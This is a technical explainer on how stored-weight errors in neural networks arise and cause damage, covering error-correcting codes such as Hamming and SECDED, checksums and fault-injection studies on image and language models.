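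Concentrated damage is often worse, and averaging repeated readings, a common remedy for noise, does not reduce it. Kabir and colleagues show that averaging k independent noisy readings divides the noise variance by k. A corrupted weight, however, returns the same wrong number each time it is read.

For errors chosen by an attacker, having to use one error for all queries is actually a handicap. Writing ℓ for the loss on one example,

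max over δ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(w + δ; xᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σ max over δᵢ of ℓ(w + δᵢ; xᵢ).

The left side allows one weight error for all n examples, and the right side allows a separate error for each. Suppose w has length 1 and there are 100 correctly classified inputs, also of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. An attacker who can add a separate error of length r to each input can push every score towards the wrong side by r. A single weight error of length r can push the scores that way by at most r/10 on average. But the weight attacker has to act only once, while the input attacker must tamper with all 100 inputs.

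Input errors can persist too, as with the badly calibrated vibration sensor. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every image. At worst, such a constant error makes a linear model give the same answer for every input. A weight error can do more damage, since adding −2w to the weights w reverses every answer.

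Not every weight error persists or affects every query. A weight has no effect when the signal it multiplies is zero, which happens often in networks with ReLU activations. In analog chips, noise can also be fresh each time. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) says noise can enter when the chip reads out a weight, during the calculation, or when results pass to the next layer. If the readout noise is fresh, running the same query several times and averaging the scores does help.

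### No later data to average it out

With random label noise, a larger training set brings the learned weights closer to the right direction. More training data cannot correct an error that arises after training, but there are two other sources of protection against such errors.

Errors can cancel across weights instead of across examples. A score that is the sum of a million equal terms, each with an independent 10% error, has a relative error of only about 0.01%. The cancellation is weaker if the terms themselves largely cancel, and it fails if one error is far larger than the rest.

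Training can also prepare a model for later noise. According to *Denoising Noisy Neural Networks* (2021), engineers cope with noisy weights by retraining the network with artificial weight noise. Borras and colleagues ran more than 200,000 experiments to see how networks adapt to noise added to their intermediate results. When the noise had a fixed size, the networks learned larger weights, which made the signal stronger relative to the noise. Larger weights don't help when the noise grows with the signal, but some networks on simple tasks became extremely robust to this kind of noise by learning to use nearly binary signals.

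This preparation depends on knowing the noise in advance. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) trained a model at one noise level and tested it at others. Accuracy was best when the levels matched, and it declined as the gap between them grew. A match is hard to guarantee on analog hardware, because the noise varies with temperature and between devices.

### What a small error costs

For small weight errors, calculus gives the cost. Let g be the slope of the loss L at the trained weights and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

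L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Suppose the errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope term averages to zero. In the curvature term, the products of different errors average to zero as well, and only the squares remain:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ² tr(H),

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. At a minimum of the loss, g is zero, so the slope term vanishes for every error and not only on average.

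High curvature therefore reduces how far an error in λ moves a weight, but increases how much a storage error raises the training objective. In the earlier ridge example, the weight was 0.909 and the curvature 110. A 10% error in the stored weight raises the objective by ½ × 110 × 0.0909² ≈ 0.45. A 10% error in λ moves the weight by only 0.0082, which raises the objective by about 0.004, less than a hundredth as much. This comparison seems to favour the "hardest case" view only because the two errors are equal percentages. Setting λ ten times too high, an ordinary mistake, raises the objective by about 9.2, or 20 times as much as the storage error.

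For an error of length r, the slope term is largest, at r‖g‖, when the error points straight up the slope. A random error spreads its length over all n directions, so the part along the slope is typically about r/√n, and the slope term is about √n times smaller than in the worst case. Zhang, Luo and colleagues derive the full distribution of the ratio between the random and worst-case slope terms. With a million weights, 95% of random errors have less than 0.2% of the worst first-order effect. Sun and colleagues describe the surroundings of trained weights as "generally flattish except for certain steep directions".

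The √n gap requires a nonzero slope. At a minimum, where the slope is zero, the worst error increases the loss by the average error's increase multiplied by the ratio of the largest curvature to the mean curvature. That ratio can be anywhere from 1 to n.

Inputs also have a gap between random and worst-case noise, but it is smaller because they have fewer dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so √n is about 390. For a network with 25 million weights, √n is 5,000. Tests with random noise are therefore an even poorer guide to the worst case for weights than for inputs.

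All of these formulas assume that the slope and curvature stay roughly constant over the length of the error. For example, the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), is nearly flat for a correctly classified example with a score of s = 5. If a weight error lowers that score by 10, the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.4, but it actually rises by 5.0. The expansion can also fail at the kinks of ReLU activations, and it does not apply directly to accuracy, which changes in jumps.

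### Errors too large for the expansion

A flip in a high exponent bit of a floating-point weight can turn a small weight into one of about 10³⁶, far outside the range of these formulas. The effect depends on the signal the weight multiplies. If the signal is zero, nothing changes. If the product is very large and negative, a ReLU outputs zero, and the network loses one neuron's contribution. If the product is very large and positive, it can outweigh everything else in the later layers, and the network may give the same answer to every query that activates the damaged weight.

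No single label error of the usual kind has nearly this large an effect. A wrong label in the motor model changes the sum used to compute the weights by twice that example's contribution. But the jump is this large because of the number format, not because the number is a parameter. The same bit flip in a feature stored in floating point produces an equally absurd input, though usually for only one query.

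Very large errors are also easy to recognise. If all the trained weights lie between −2 and 2, a simple range check catches a weight of 10³⁶. Qin and colleagues switched off error correction in their experiments and found that a simple detection method made networks more robust, in some cases by orders of magnitude. They also proposed a different binary representation of the weights, in which the distortion from bit flips in theory shrinks towards zero as the number of bits per weight grows.

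### Growth through the layers

The worry about depth is old. Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990), in *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, analysed networks of simple threshold units and found that the chance of a wrong output rises with the number of layers. Tsai and colleagues give a worst-case bound for modern networks. If every weight in one layer changes by at most ε, the gap between two class scores changes by at most

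ε × (total signal entering the layer) × (product of the sizes of the later layers).

The size of a middle layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. The size of the last layer is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. Ten middle layers of size 2 would multiply the bound by 1,024. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) derives a similar product for neurons that send wrong values.

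However, depth does not make weights a harder case than inputs, because an input error passes through every layer, while an error in a late weight passes through only a few. Depth should make early errors matter more than late ones. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tested this by adding noise to one layer of an image-recognition network at a time, and found that noise in earlier layers reduced accuracy more. Weight errors are still worse than input errors in one respect, because they can arise in every layer at once.

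Errors compound when a signal passes through many multiplications. Suppose there are 50, and each multiplier has an independent random relative error eᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation 10%. The output is the correct value times (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…(1 + e₅₀). This product has an average of 1, and its square has an average of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64, because each factor contributes 1 + 0.1². The relative variance is therefore about 0.64, which makes the standard deviation of the output about 80% of the correct value. If all 50 multipliers were instead 10% too high, the output would be about 117 times the correct value.

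Real networks are wide as well as deep. If each step instead added up 100 equal terms with independent 10% errors, the relative variance per step would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the typical error after 50 steps would be 7%. Some parts of a network can also damp errors. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, and skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, may make a network more stable.

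In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) measured how noise grows in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. They added fresh noise to the neurons, not to stored weights, so their results cover how errors travel through a network but not how long they last. In a network with three hidden layers, the three sets of weights after the first hidden layer multiplied the noise variance by about 13, 17 and 24 respectively. Noise in the first hidden layer, which passes through all three sets, reduced accuracy the most.

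The multipliers are only part of the explanation. These networks use sigmoid activations, whose slope is at most 1/4, so each activation divides the variance of a small error by at least 16. That roughly cancels the factors of 13 and 17. Maksimov and colleagues did find that the sigmoid filters noise, with networks more accurate when the noise entered before the activation than after it.

### Noticing the error and undoing it

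A corrupted model still produces ordinary-looking answers. When the storage error in the motor model changed a score from 1 to −0.5, nothing about the new score showed that it was wrong. A faulty sensor reading is sometimes easier to catch, because an operator can compare it with earlier readings or with a second sensor.

The people who run the model can supply the missing reference, and weight errors are easier to catch because they persist. Suppose they keep 500 typical test inputs and the answers the intact model gave. If a weight error changes 1% of answers, the chance that all 500 stay the same is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This test would not detect a sensor that misreads one motor tomorrow. It would probably also miss a weight error that affects one query in a million, but comparing the weights with a saved copy would find that error.

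The saved copy is also the best argument against calling parameter noise the hardest kind. The correct value of a stored weight is the number that training produced, so an exact copy can exist. The other kinds of noise often have no such original to restore. Kabir and colleagues point out that a sensor's measurements may be noisy before anyone encodes them, so the clean data never exist in digital form. If the mechanic misjudges a motor and nobody inspects it again, the right label may not exist anywhere either. Restoring weights has limits, though. A stuck memory cell will corrupt the restored value again, an analog device may be unable to hold the exact number, and a remote device may have no access to a backup. A model that keeps learning in use also needs new copies as its weights change.

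Whether parameter noise is the hardest kind depends on whether "hardest" refers to the damage it does, how hard it is to detect or how hard it is to repair. A single flipped exponent bit can do more damage than a single wrong label, but small random errors in millions of weights may do almost none. Parameter noise is difficult to detect from one output, but fairly easy to detect by testing the model on inputs with known correct answers. Repair can be as simple as copying over an intact file of the weights, whereas malicious training examples can make it impossible to find a good model with any amount of data.

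## The argument for protecting parameters with error-correcting codes

Restoring weights from a saved copy works only after someone has noticed that they are wrong. An error-correcting code moves both steps into the memory hardware. The hardware stores a few check bits with each block of weights, tests the block whenever the computer reads it, and repairs a small error before the weights reach the processor. Assembled from papers on memories and on machine learning, the argument for protecting parameters this way has five premises:

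1. Computers write parameters rarely and read them often.
2. A clean copy of the parameters exists when the hardware encodes them.
3. Small errors in parameters can do great harm.
4. A code restores the exact bits at modest cost.
5. The code requires no retraining and no knowledge of the model.

### Why codes suit parameters better than data

Large language models closely fit the premise about writing and reading. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer writes such a model's weights once, when it loads the model, and reads them at every decode step (the calculation that produces the next piece of text). Long storage gives errors time to build up. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) protects only the weights of image-recognition networks, partly because an intermediate result lasts milliseconds, so a bit flip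 is unlikely to hit it.

Strong codes are also more practical when data are rarely written. Some codes compute their check bits over blocks of two kilobytes, so changing 32 bytes can mean reading and rewriting the whole block. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference*, put the traffic at 2,176 bytes, 68 times the size of the change. That much traffic is a serious drawback for data that change constantly, but it hardly matters for weights that stay the same after loading.

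The premise fails during training, which writes the weights heavily as well as reading them, as *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) notes. Reading can also do harm if large models are kept in flash memory, as some engineers propose. Repeated reads disturb the data stored in flash and eventually force the memory to rewrite it, according to *Synapse* (2026).

The premise about a clean copy separates parameters most sharply from inputs and labels. Sala and colleagues describe the usual aim of a code as returning the data that the computer wrote. The hardware computes the check bits when it writes the data, so the code preserves whatever values it receives, even a faulty sensor reading, a mechanic's wrong label, or bad weights learned from such a label.

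Codes still help with inputs and labels that go wrong after they are recorded, for instance on the way from a sensor to a central computer. But Kabir and colleagues say that cheap, low-power sensors may not have the energy for a powerful code. Their method relies instead on repeated readings, which need no clean original.

A flip in a high exponent bit can make a small weight enormous, which supports the claim that small errors can do great harm. But a flip in the lowest bit barely changes a weight, so *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) overstates the risk when it says that any modification of the weights can significantly affect accuracy. The argument for error-correcting codes requires only that some flips do great harm and that nobody can predict which bits will flip.

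Ordinary memory codes protect weights in the same way as any other data, so they work for a model of any design. NVIDIA lists single-bit error correction among the memory features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors, and models running on them need no changes to benefit. Guan and colleagues consider this generality a weakness, because a code that is not tailored to the network can add more overhead than the network needs.

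### From parity to SECDED

The simplest check is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that the whole block contains an even number of 1s. The data 1100 contain two 1s, so their parity bit is 0. Any single flip makes the count odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Two flips make the count even again, so the errors go undetected.

*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes relay computers for which detecting errors was not enough. Two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. Built-in checks caught the failures, but the machines ran unattended at night and at weekends, and a detected error often stopped the computation. Hamming solved this with several overlapping parity checks, chosen so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error.

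The Hamming (7,4) code stores four data bits in a seven-bit word. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data. Each position number is a sum of one or more of 1, 2 and 4 (for example, 5 = 4 + 1), and each check covers the positions whose sum includes its own number. To store the data 1100, the hardware puts the four bits in the data positions in order and sets the check bits so that each check covers an even number of 1s, which gives 0111100. Suppose position 5 then flips, as in an example Hamming uses.

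| Check | Positions covered | Bits in 0111100 | Bits in 0111000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0 (even) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (odd) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 (even) | 1, 1, 0, 0 (even) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 (even) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (odd) |

Checks 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the decoder flips position 5 back. If a check bit had flipped instead, only its own check would have failed, and the sum would again have given the right position.

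This code cannot correct two errors. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, check 4 passes because it covers both, while checks 1 and 2 fail. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 3, so the decoder flips position 3, which was correct, and the word now has three errors.

SECDED prevents this with one more parity bit, which covers the whole word. A single error makes the total number of 1s odd, and two errors leave it even. If the total is even but other checks fail, the decoder reports an uncorrectable error and does not change the word.

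The number of check bits follows from counting. With k checks there are 2ᵏ patterns of passing and failing. One pattern must mean "no error", and each of the m data bits and k check bits needs a pattern of its own, so

2ᵏ ≥ m + k + 1.

For 64 data bits, six check bits give 64 patterns, which is too few, and seven give 128, which is enough. The overall parity bit brings the total to eight, a redundancy of 8/64, or 12.5%. For four data bits, SECDED needs four check bits, a redundancy of 100%. Longer blocks need fewer check bits per data bit but are more likely to contain two errors.

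### Whether the cost is modest

The redundancy these codes add depends on the hardware. Qin and colleagues put it at 10% to 20% for memories that keep their data without power. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 12.5% for common server memory and 6.25% for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that supply data to AI processors. A typical high-reliability server with DDR5 memory uses one code inside the memory chips and another in the memory controller, which together add about 33% to storage.

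Check bits also use bandwidth and energy, and a small increase in size can have a large effect if a model barely fits in on-chip memory. *SANAI* (2026) considers a conventional code that adds 14 check bits to every sixteen 8-bit weights, which increases storage by 10.94%. For a model that nearly fills one megabyte of on-chip memory, this pushes the weights into external memory. The paper estimates that fetching them for one prediction then takes 186 microjoules instead of 1.3.

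Both *SANAI* and Guan and colleagues avoid extra storage by placing the check bits inside the weights. In most of the networks that Guan and colleagues examined, more than 99% of the 8-bit weights have a magnitude below 64, so one of their eight bits carries no information and can hold a check bit. However, their method requires retraining the network so that larger weights occur only in fixed positions. *SANAI*'s method changed 11% of the weights in one small network by 2 units. These designs save space but give up other advantages in the standard argument, which are that the model needs no retraining and that the code preserves its exact weights.

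### A model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose a memory holds 7 billion 16-bit parameters, or 112 billion bits, at a bit error rate of p = 10⁻⁶. Without an error-correcting code, about 112,000 bits are wrong. About 7,000 of these are the top exponent bit of a parameter.

SECDED groups the weights in fours, giving 1.75 billion words of 72 bits each. The decoder can repair any word with one error, so only words with two or more matter. A 72-bit word contains 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs of bits, and both bits of a given pair are wrong with probability p². The chance of two or more errors is therefore about

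2,556 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹,

and the expected number of bad words is 1.75 × 10⁹ × 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.5. Instead of 112,000 wrong bits, the model has four or five bad words, which contain at most 20 weights. The decoder will almost certainly report all of them, because the chance that any word in the model has three errors is only about one in 10,000.

At p = 10⁻³, the same code leaves far more damage.

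| Expected number | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data bits without a code | 112,000 | 112 million |
| Words with two or more errors | 4.5 | 4.3 million |
| Words with exactly three errors | 0.0001 | 97,000 |

The number of uncorrectable words grows roughly with the square of the error rate p, so a thousandfold rise in p increases it nearly a millionfold. At the higher rate, SECDED still removes about 93% of the wrong data bits, but one word in 400 has errors it cannot correct. A computer that stops at every uncorrectable error could not finish reading the weights even once.

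The highest p at which a short code is adequate depends on how many decoding failures the operator accepts. Xie and colleagues simulated three language models and allowed at most one decoding failure per billion tokens (pieces of text). The short codes built into HBM met this target up to p = 10⁻⁷ and missed it at 10⁻⁶. A longer code met it up to 10⁻³.

The longer code works in two stages. Each 32-byte chunk has four check bytes, which can repair up to two wrong bytes. If more than two are wrong, the decoder marks the whole chunk as lost, and a second code, spanning two kilobytes, reconstructs it. At p = 10⁻⁴, with independent errors, about one chunk in 270,000 needs the second stage, and the chance that a two-kilobyte block remains damaged is below 10⁻¹⁸. The extra check bits reduce throughput by about 21% even when there are no errors.

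Frequent correction can also keep a short code adequate, because p is the share of bits that have gone wrong since the last correction. Many memory controllers "scrub" the memory by periodically reading every word and writing back the corrected version. If p would reach 10⁻⁶ after ten days, daily scrubbing holds it to about 10⁻⁷. The expected number of bad words is then about 0.045 per day, or 0.45 over the ten days instead of 4.5.

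### When the assumptions fail

The SECDED calculation assumes that errors are rare, independent, introduced after encoding, and confined to memory. The figures for p = 10⁻³ show what happens when errors are not rare.

Errors in modern memory are probably not independent, because neighbouring cells share circuits. Kim and colleagues report that one defect in DDR5 memory can corrupt up to 16 bits in a single read. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* found that errors in GPU memory also cluster when a particle beam strikes it.

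Clusters are a problem because the decoder can mistake three errors in one block for a single error, since both make the overall parity odd. Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, simulated every combination of three errors in a 72-bit word with a common type of SECDED code. In 56.45% of cases, the decoder flipped a fourth bit that had been correct and treated the word as repaired. This happens so often because the code's eight checks allow 128 patterns that indicate an odd number of errors, and 72 of those, or 56.25%, point to a single bit. In the other 43.55% of cases, the decoder reported an uncorrectable error. Four errors went unnoticed in only 0.82% of cases.

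Even a small share of clustered faults would overturn the reassuring result for p = 10⁻⁶. The 7-billion-parameter model occupies 126 billion bits with its check bits, so about 126,000 faults occur. If one fault in a thousand hits three bits of the same word instead of one, about 126 words have three errors, whereas with independent faults the chance of even one such word was about one in 10,000. At the rate Thunig and colleagues measured, the decoder would miscorrect about 71 of the 126. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip could create such clusters deliberately.

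Using two codes in sequence can itself create clusters of errors. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate for memory chips with an internal code that corrects single errors. When two bits fail, this code wrongly flips a third about 45% of the time. A SECDED code in the memory controller then miscorrects about 55% of those triple errors. Roughly a quarter of double errors therefore go undetected, whereas SECDED alone would have reported them all. DDR5 chips limit the problem by confining such miscorrections to a small region of memory.

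Engineers can choose codes that match the way errors cluster. Reed–Solomon codes treat a group of bits, often eight, as one symbol, so eight wrong bits in the same symbol count as a single error. Correcting one wrong symbol at an unknown position takes two check symbols. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes codes based on the clusters found in its beam tests, and reports a risk of silent corruption up to 100,000 times lower than with SECDED.

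Errors can also arise before or while the computer writes the weights to memory. If a file of weights is already corrupt when the computer loads it, the code preserves the corruption. A bit can also flip between the memory controller and the memory chip. Kim and colleagues note that the controller's code does not check data until the computer reads them, so the wrong bit is stored. A code inside the memory chip would compute its check bits from the corrupted data. The controller's code can still correct a single wrong bit at each read, but a second flip in the same word would make that word uncorrectable. Since the computer writes the weights only once, the wrong bit may stay in memory as long as the model is loaded.

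Codes on stored data also do nothing about a processor that reads the right weights and multiplies them incorrectly.

### Checksums, hashes and clean copies

A checksum is a number computed from a whole block of data, such as the sum of its values. A program checks the block by computing the number again and comparing it with the stored one. For the 14-gigabyte, 7-billion-parameter model, a 32-bit checksum on every four-kilobyte page would need only 14 megabytes, compared with 1.75 gigabytes for SECDED. A good checksum of this length fails to detect random corruption about once in four billion cases.

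However, a checksum only identifies which page is wrong, so the computer has to reload that page from a clean copy. At p = 10⁻⁶, about 110,000 pages contain an error, and replacing them requires reloading 450 megabytes. At p = 10⁻¹², the whole model would probably contain no errors, and reloading an occasional page would take far fewer resources than storing 1.75 gigabytes of check bits. The case for correction in place is therefore strongest at intermediate error rates, where errors are too common for constant reloading but rare enough that few words contain two. With checksums, the model may also use wrong weights between tests, whereas SECDED checks every word at every read.

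A cryptographic hash condenses a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string under the hashes in common use. Hashes therefore also reveal deliberate changes, including those an attacker designs to leave a simple checksum unchanged. This protection fails if the attacker can also replace the stored hash.

| Method | Extra storage for the 14-gigabyte model | Errors detected | Repair |
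|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED | 1.75 gigabytes | one or two wrong bits per word | one wrong bit per word, at each read |
| Checksum on each page | 14 megabytes | almost all random errors | none |
| Hash of the whole file | 32 bytes | practically any change | none |
| Clean copy on disk | 14 gigabytes | any difference, by comparison | all stored errors, after a delay |

Reloading can repair damage of any size, including clusters of errors that a code cannot correct, provided the memory cells still work. Reloading the whole model takes about three seconds from a disk that reads five gigabytes a second.

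Some designs combine detection and correction. Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, use checksums to find damaged pieces of memory and a long Reed–Solomon code to repair them. Thunig and colleagues use a checksum to catch SECDED's miscorrections. Their program recomputes the checksum only after the memory hardware reports an error, since SECDED detects almost every error even when it repairs the wrong bit. In simulations with three-bit errors, this reduced silent corruption from miscorrected words by 98.5%, while the programs executed 29% more instructions. Part of that overhead comes from updating the checksum whenever the data change, and a model's weights don't change while it is in use.

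On current hardware, a code and a clean copy are usually used together. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, when an NVIDIA graphics processor detects an error that it cannot correct, the driver terminates the affected program and takes the faulty page of memory out of use. The operator then has to restart the model from a clean file. At p = 10⁻⁶, the first of the model's four or five bad words would cause such an interruption.

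## Experiments that add random errors to stored weights

Researchers use fault injection to find out how errors in stored weights affect a model's answers. They deliberately damage a copy of a trained model and test it, because the number of wrong bits that an error-correcting code misses does not show how the damaged model will answer questions.

In the most common design, the experimenter copies the weights, flips each stored bit with probability p, and runs the damaged copy on a standard test. The experimenter then repeats this with a clean copy and a new random seed, which determines which bits flip. Qin and colleagues made 40 damaged copies at each error rate. If a model has N weights of 16 bits each, a damaged copy contains 16Np wrong bits on average.

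Other researchers inject one fault per run. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight of a language model, ran one query and flipped the bits back. They flipped two because they assumed an error-correcting code would already have repaired a single flipped bit. Testing every possible fault could take trillions of runs, so they injected a random sample of more than 13 million faults, some of them in calculations rather than weights.

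### Why averages can hide rare disasters

Average accuracy across damaged copies of a model can hide rare failures. If 95 of 100 copies keep an accuracy of 90% and five drop to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, the average is 86%. The average would also be 86% if every copy scored 86%, but only in the first case would someone who runs a single copy have a one-in-twenty chance of getting a useless model.

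Small experiments can miss rare failures. If 1% of damaged copies of a model fail, a set of 40 copies contains no failure 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and a set of 100 contains none 37% of the time. Even 1,000 trials without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Early results for image networks

Qin and colleagues stored each weight as a 16-bit number between the smallest and largest weights in the network. They avoided the 16-bit floating-point format because flipping an exponent bit can change a weight by a large amount. A small network that recognised handwritten digits scored 99.6% without errors, 97.0% when 1% of its bits were wrong, and 92.2% when 1.4% were wrong.

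Qin and colleagues measured robustness as the highest error rate at which average accuracy stays above 95% of its original value. This was about 1.2% for the digit network, but only 0.002% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a larger network that told cats from dogs, it was 0.0001%. The CIFAR-10 network had about eight times as many weights as the digit network, yet it reached its limit after roughly 900 flips, compared with 63,000. They concluded that more sophisticated models and datasets are more vulnerable. The network and the task changed together, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

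In 2020, Huang, Siegel and Jiang ran a similar test on ResNet-18, a widely used image network, also trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed at low error rates but fell steeply above a threshold. They describe this pattern as common to various types of network.

A threshold does not necessarily mean that anything special happens at that rate. Suppose a model has C critical bits, any one of which ruins it when flipped, and no other bit matters. The chance that a damaged copy survives is

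(1 − p)ᶜ ≈ e^(−pC).

With C = 1,000, about 90% of copies survive at p = 10⁻⁴, 37% at 10⁻³ and almost none at 10⁻². This curve is smooth, but it appears to drop suddenly when p is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

A cliff could also arise without critical bits, if many small errors add up until they outweigh the gap between the right answer and the next best. All copies should then score about the same at a given rate, whereas critical bits should produce a mixture of good and ruined copies. Average accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but the spread between copies can. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, ran 100 trials at each error rate on ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, with numbers in the BF16 format. Accuracy was essentially unchanged up to p = 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁸, most copies remained reasonably accurate while some collapsed towards zero, as the critical-bit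 explanation predicts. At 10⁻⁷, most copies had collapsed. (These trials put errors in the network's intermediate results as well as its weights.)

Sensitivity also varies between layers. Huang, Siegel and Jiang added errors to one layer of ResNet-18 at a time and found that the same error rate did very different amounts of harm depending on the layer, so they protected some layers more than others. But the ranking of layers can depend on whether the experimenter compares them at the same error rate or the same number of errors. In the digit network of Qin and colleagues, robustness to a given error rate declined from the first convolutional layer to the fourth, because the later layers had more weights and therefore received more errors. When the number of errors was equal, the layers with more weights tolerated them better.

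The earlier finding that noise in early layers hurts image networks most did not hold for three language models. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected errors into the models' intermediate results and found that the last three or four blocks of layers were the most sensitive. One model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored between 81.3% and 82.2% on science questions with an error in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with an error in the last three. They suggest that later blocks partly correct early errors, while an error near the end has no blocks left to correct it. The differences are small, and the experiment did not alter stored weights, so it is weak evidence about which weights most need protection.

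### Random flips in language models

The usual score for damage to a language model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts a text. If the model gives probability qᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower values are better.

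In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model, with 8-bit weights and a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. They flipped bits only in the large weight matrices, which hold about 85 million weights, so each damaged copy had about 200,000 wrong bits. Most of the 500 copies stayed close to normal perplexity. In 26 copies (5.2%), perplexity rose above 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

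Liu and Chen then traced the damage in some of the failed copies to individual bits, and flipping just one of those bits in an otherwise clean model was enough to reproduce the collapse. The bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same unusually strong signal, which reached about 6 while neighbouring signals mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Because the signal multiplies any error in the weight, the same flip did about 30 times as much damage there as it would have done in a weight that multiplies a neighbouring signal.

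These bits must be rare. If every failure came from a flip in a single critical bit, the survival formula gives e^(−pC) = 0.948, where C is the number of critical bits, so C is about 180 out of some 680 million. On this rough estimate, nearly all of the 200,000 flips in a typical copy did little harm.

Liu and Chen repeated the test at the same error rate on four larger models.

| Model (8-bit weights) | Average flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
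|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 200,000 | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 860,000 | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

Size does not determine the risk. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B received almost the same number of flips, but one failed once and the other 34 times. Average perplexity would describe these results badly, for the opposite reason to average accuracy. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the worst trial of Qwen2.5-7B alone adds more than 32 points to the average of all 1,000 trials.

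To reduce the failures, Liu and Chen mixed the strong signals with weaker ones and adjusted the weights to compensate, which leaves the model's calculations unchanged apart from rounding. None of the four larger models then failed in 1,000 trials, and the worst perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.4. This supports their explanation that strong signals cause the failures. The threshold of 100 is lenient, however, since a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with ten times its normal perplexity could still count as a success. The tests may also understate the risk because they left out some parameters, including the scale factors that convert 8-bit integers back into weights, where a single error alters a whole group of weights.

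Floating-point weights are far more fragile per flipped bit. Huang, Di and Li flipped one random bit in the 16-bit weights of models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, using a new flip for each run. When the error was present from the start of a query, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on science questions and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On HumanEval, the flip therefore caused at least about one in ten runs that would have succeeded to fail. Only one in sixteen random flips hits the top exponent bit, so flips in other positions probably do harm too. By contrast, 8-bit Llama-2-7B kept its perplexity below 100 in 999 of 1,000 trials with about 15 million flips each, though perplexity is a different and perhaps more forgiving test.

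Ko and colleagues found a similar fragility in Llama-3.2-1B with BF16 numbers. When they flipped only top exponent bits, accuracy fell to near guessing in 10 of 100 trials at an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one trial at an average of 0.15. A tenfold drop in the error rate cut failures about tenfold, as the critical-bit formula predicts when failures are rare. However, over 99% of the flips would have missed the weights, because the model has about 1 billion weights and the test involved 156 billion intermediate values. The number of stored values also complicates their finding that language models fail at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50 does, since a model with more stored values receives more flips at any given rate.

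Test scores can also miss damage that a reader would notice. In the experiments of Sun, Coalson and colleagues, faults lowered performance by an average of only 2.28% relative to the undamaged model, and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model, task and fault type. But when they inspected the generated text, its quality was significantly worse. This did not show up in their multiple-choice tests, where the model scores the listed options instead of writing an answer. Performance fell more on tasks that required generated text. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more reliable on reasoning tasks, since it could sometimes recover from a corrupted token.

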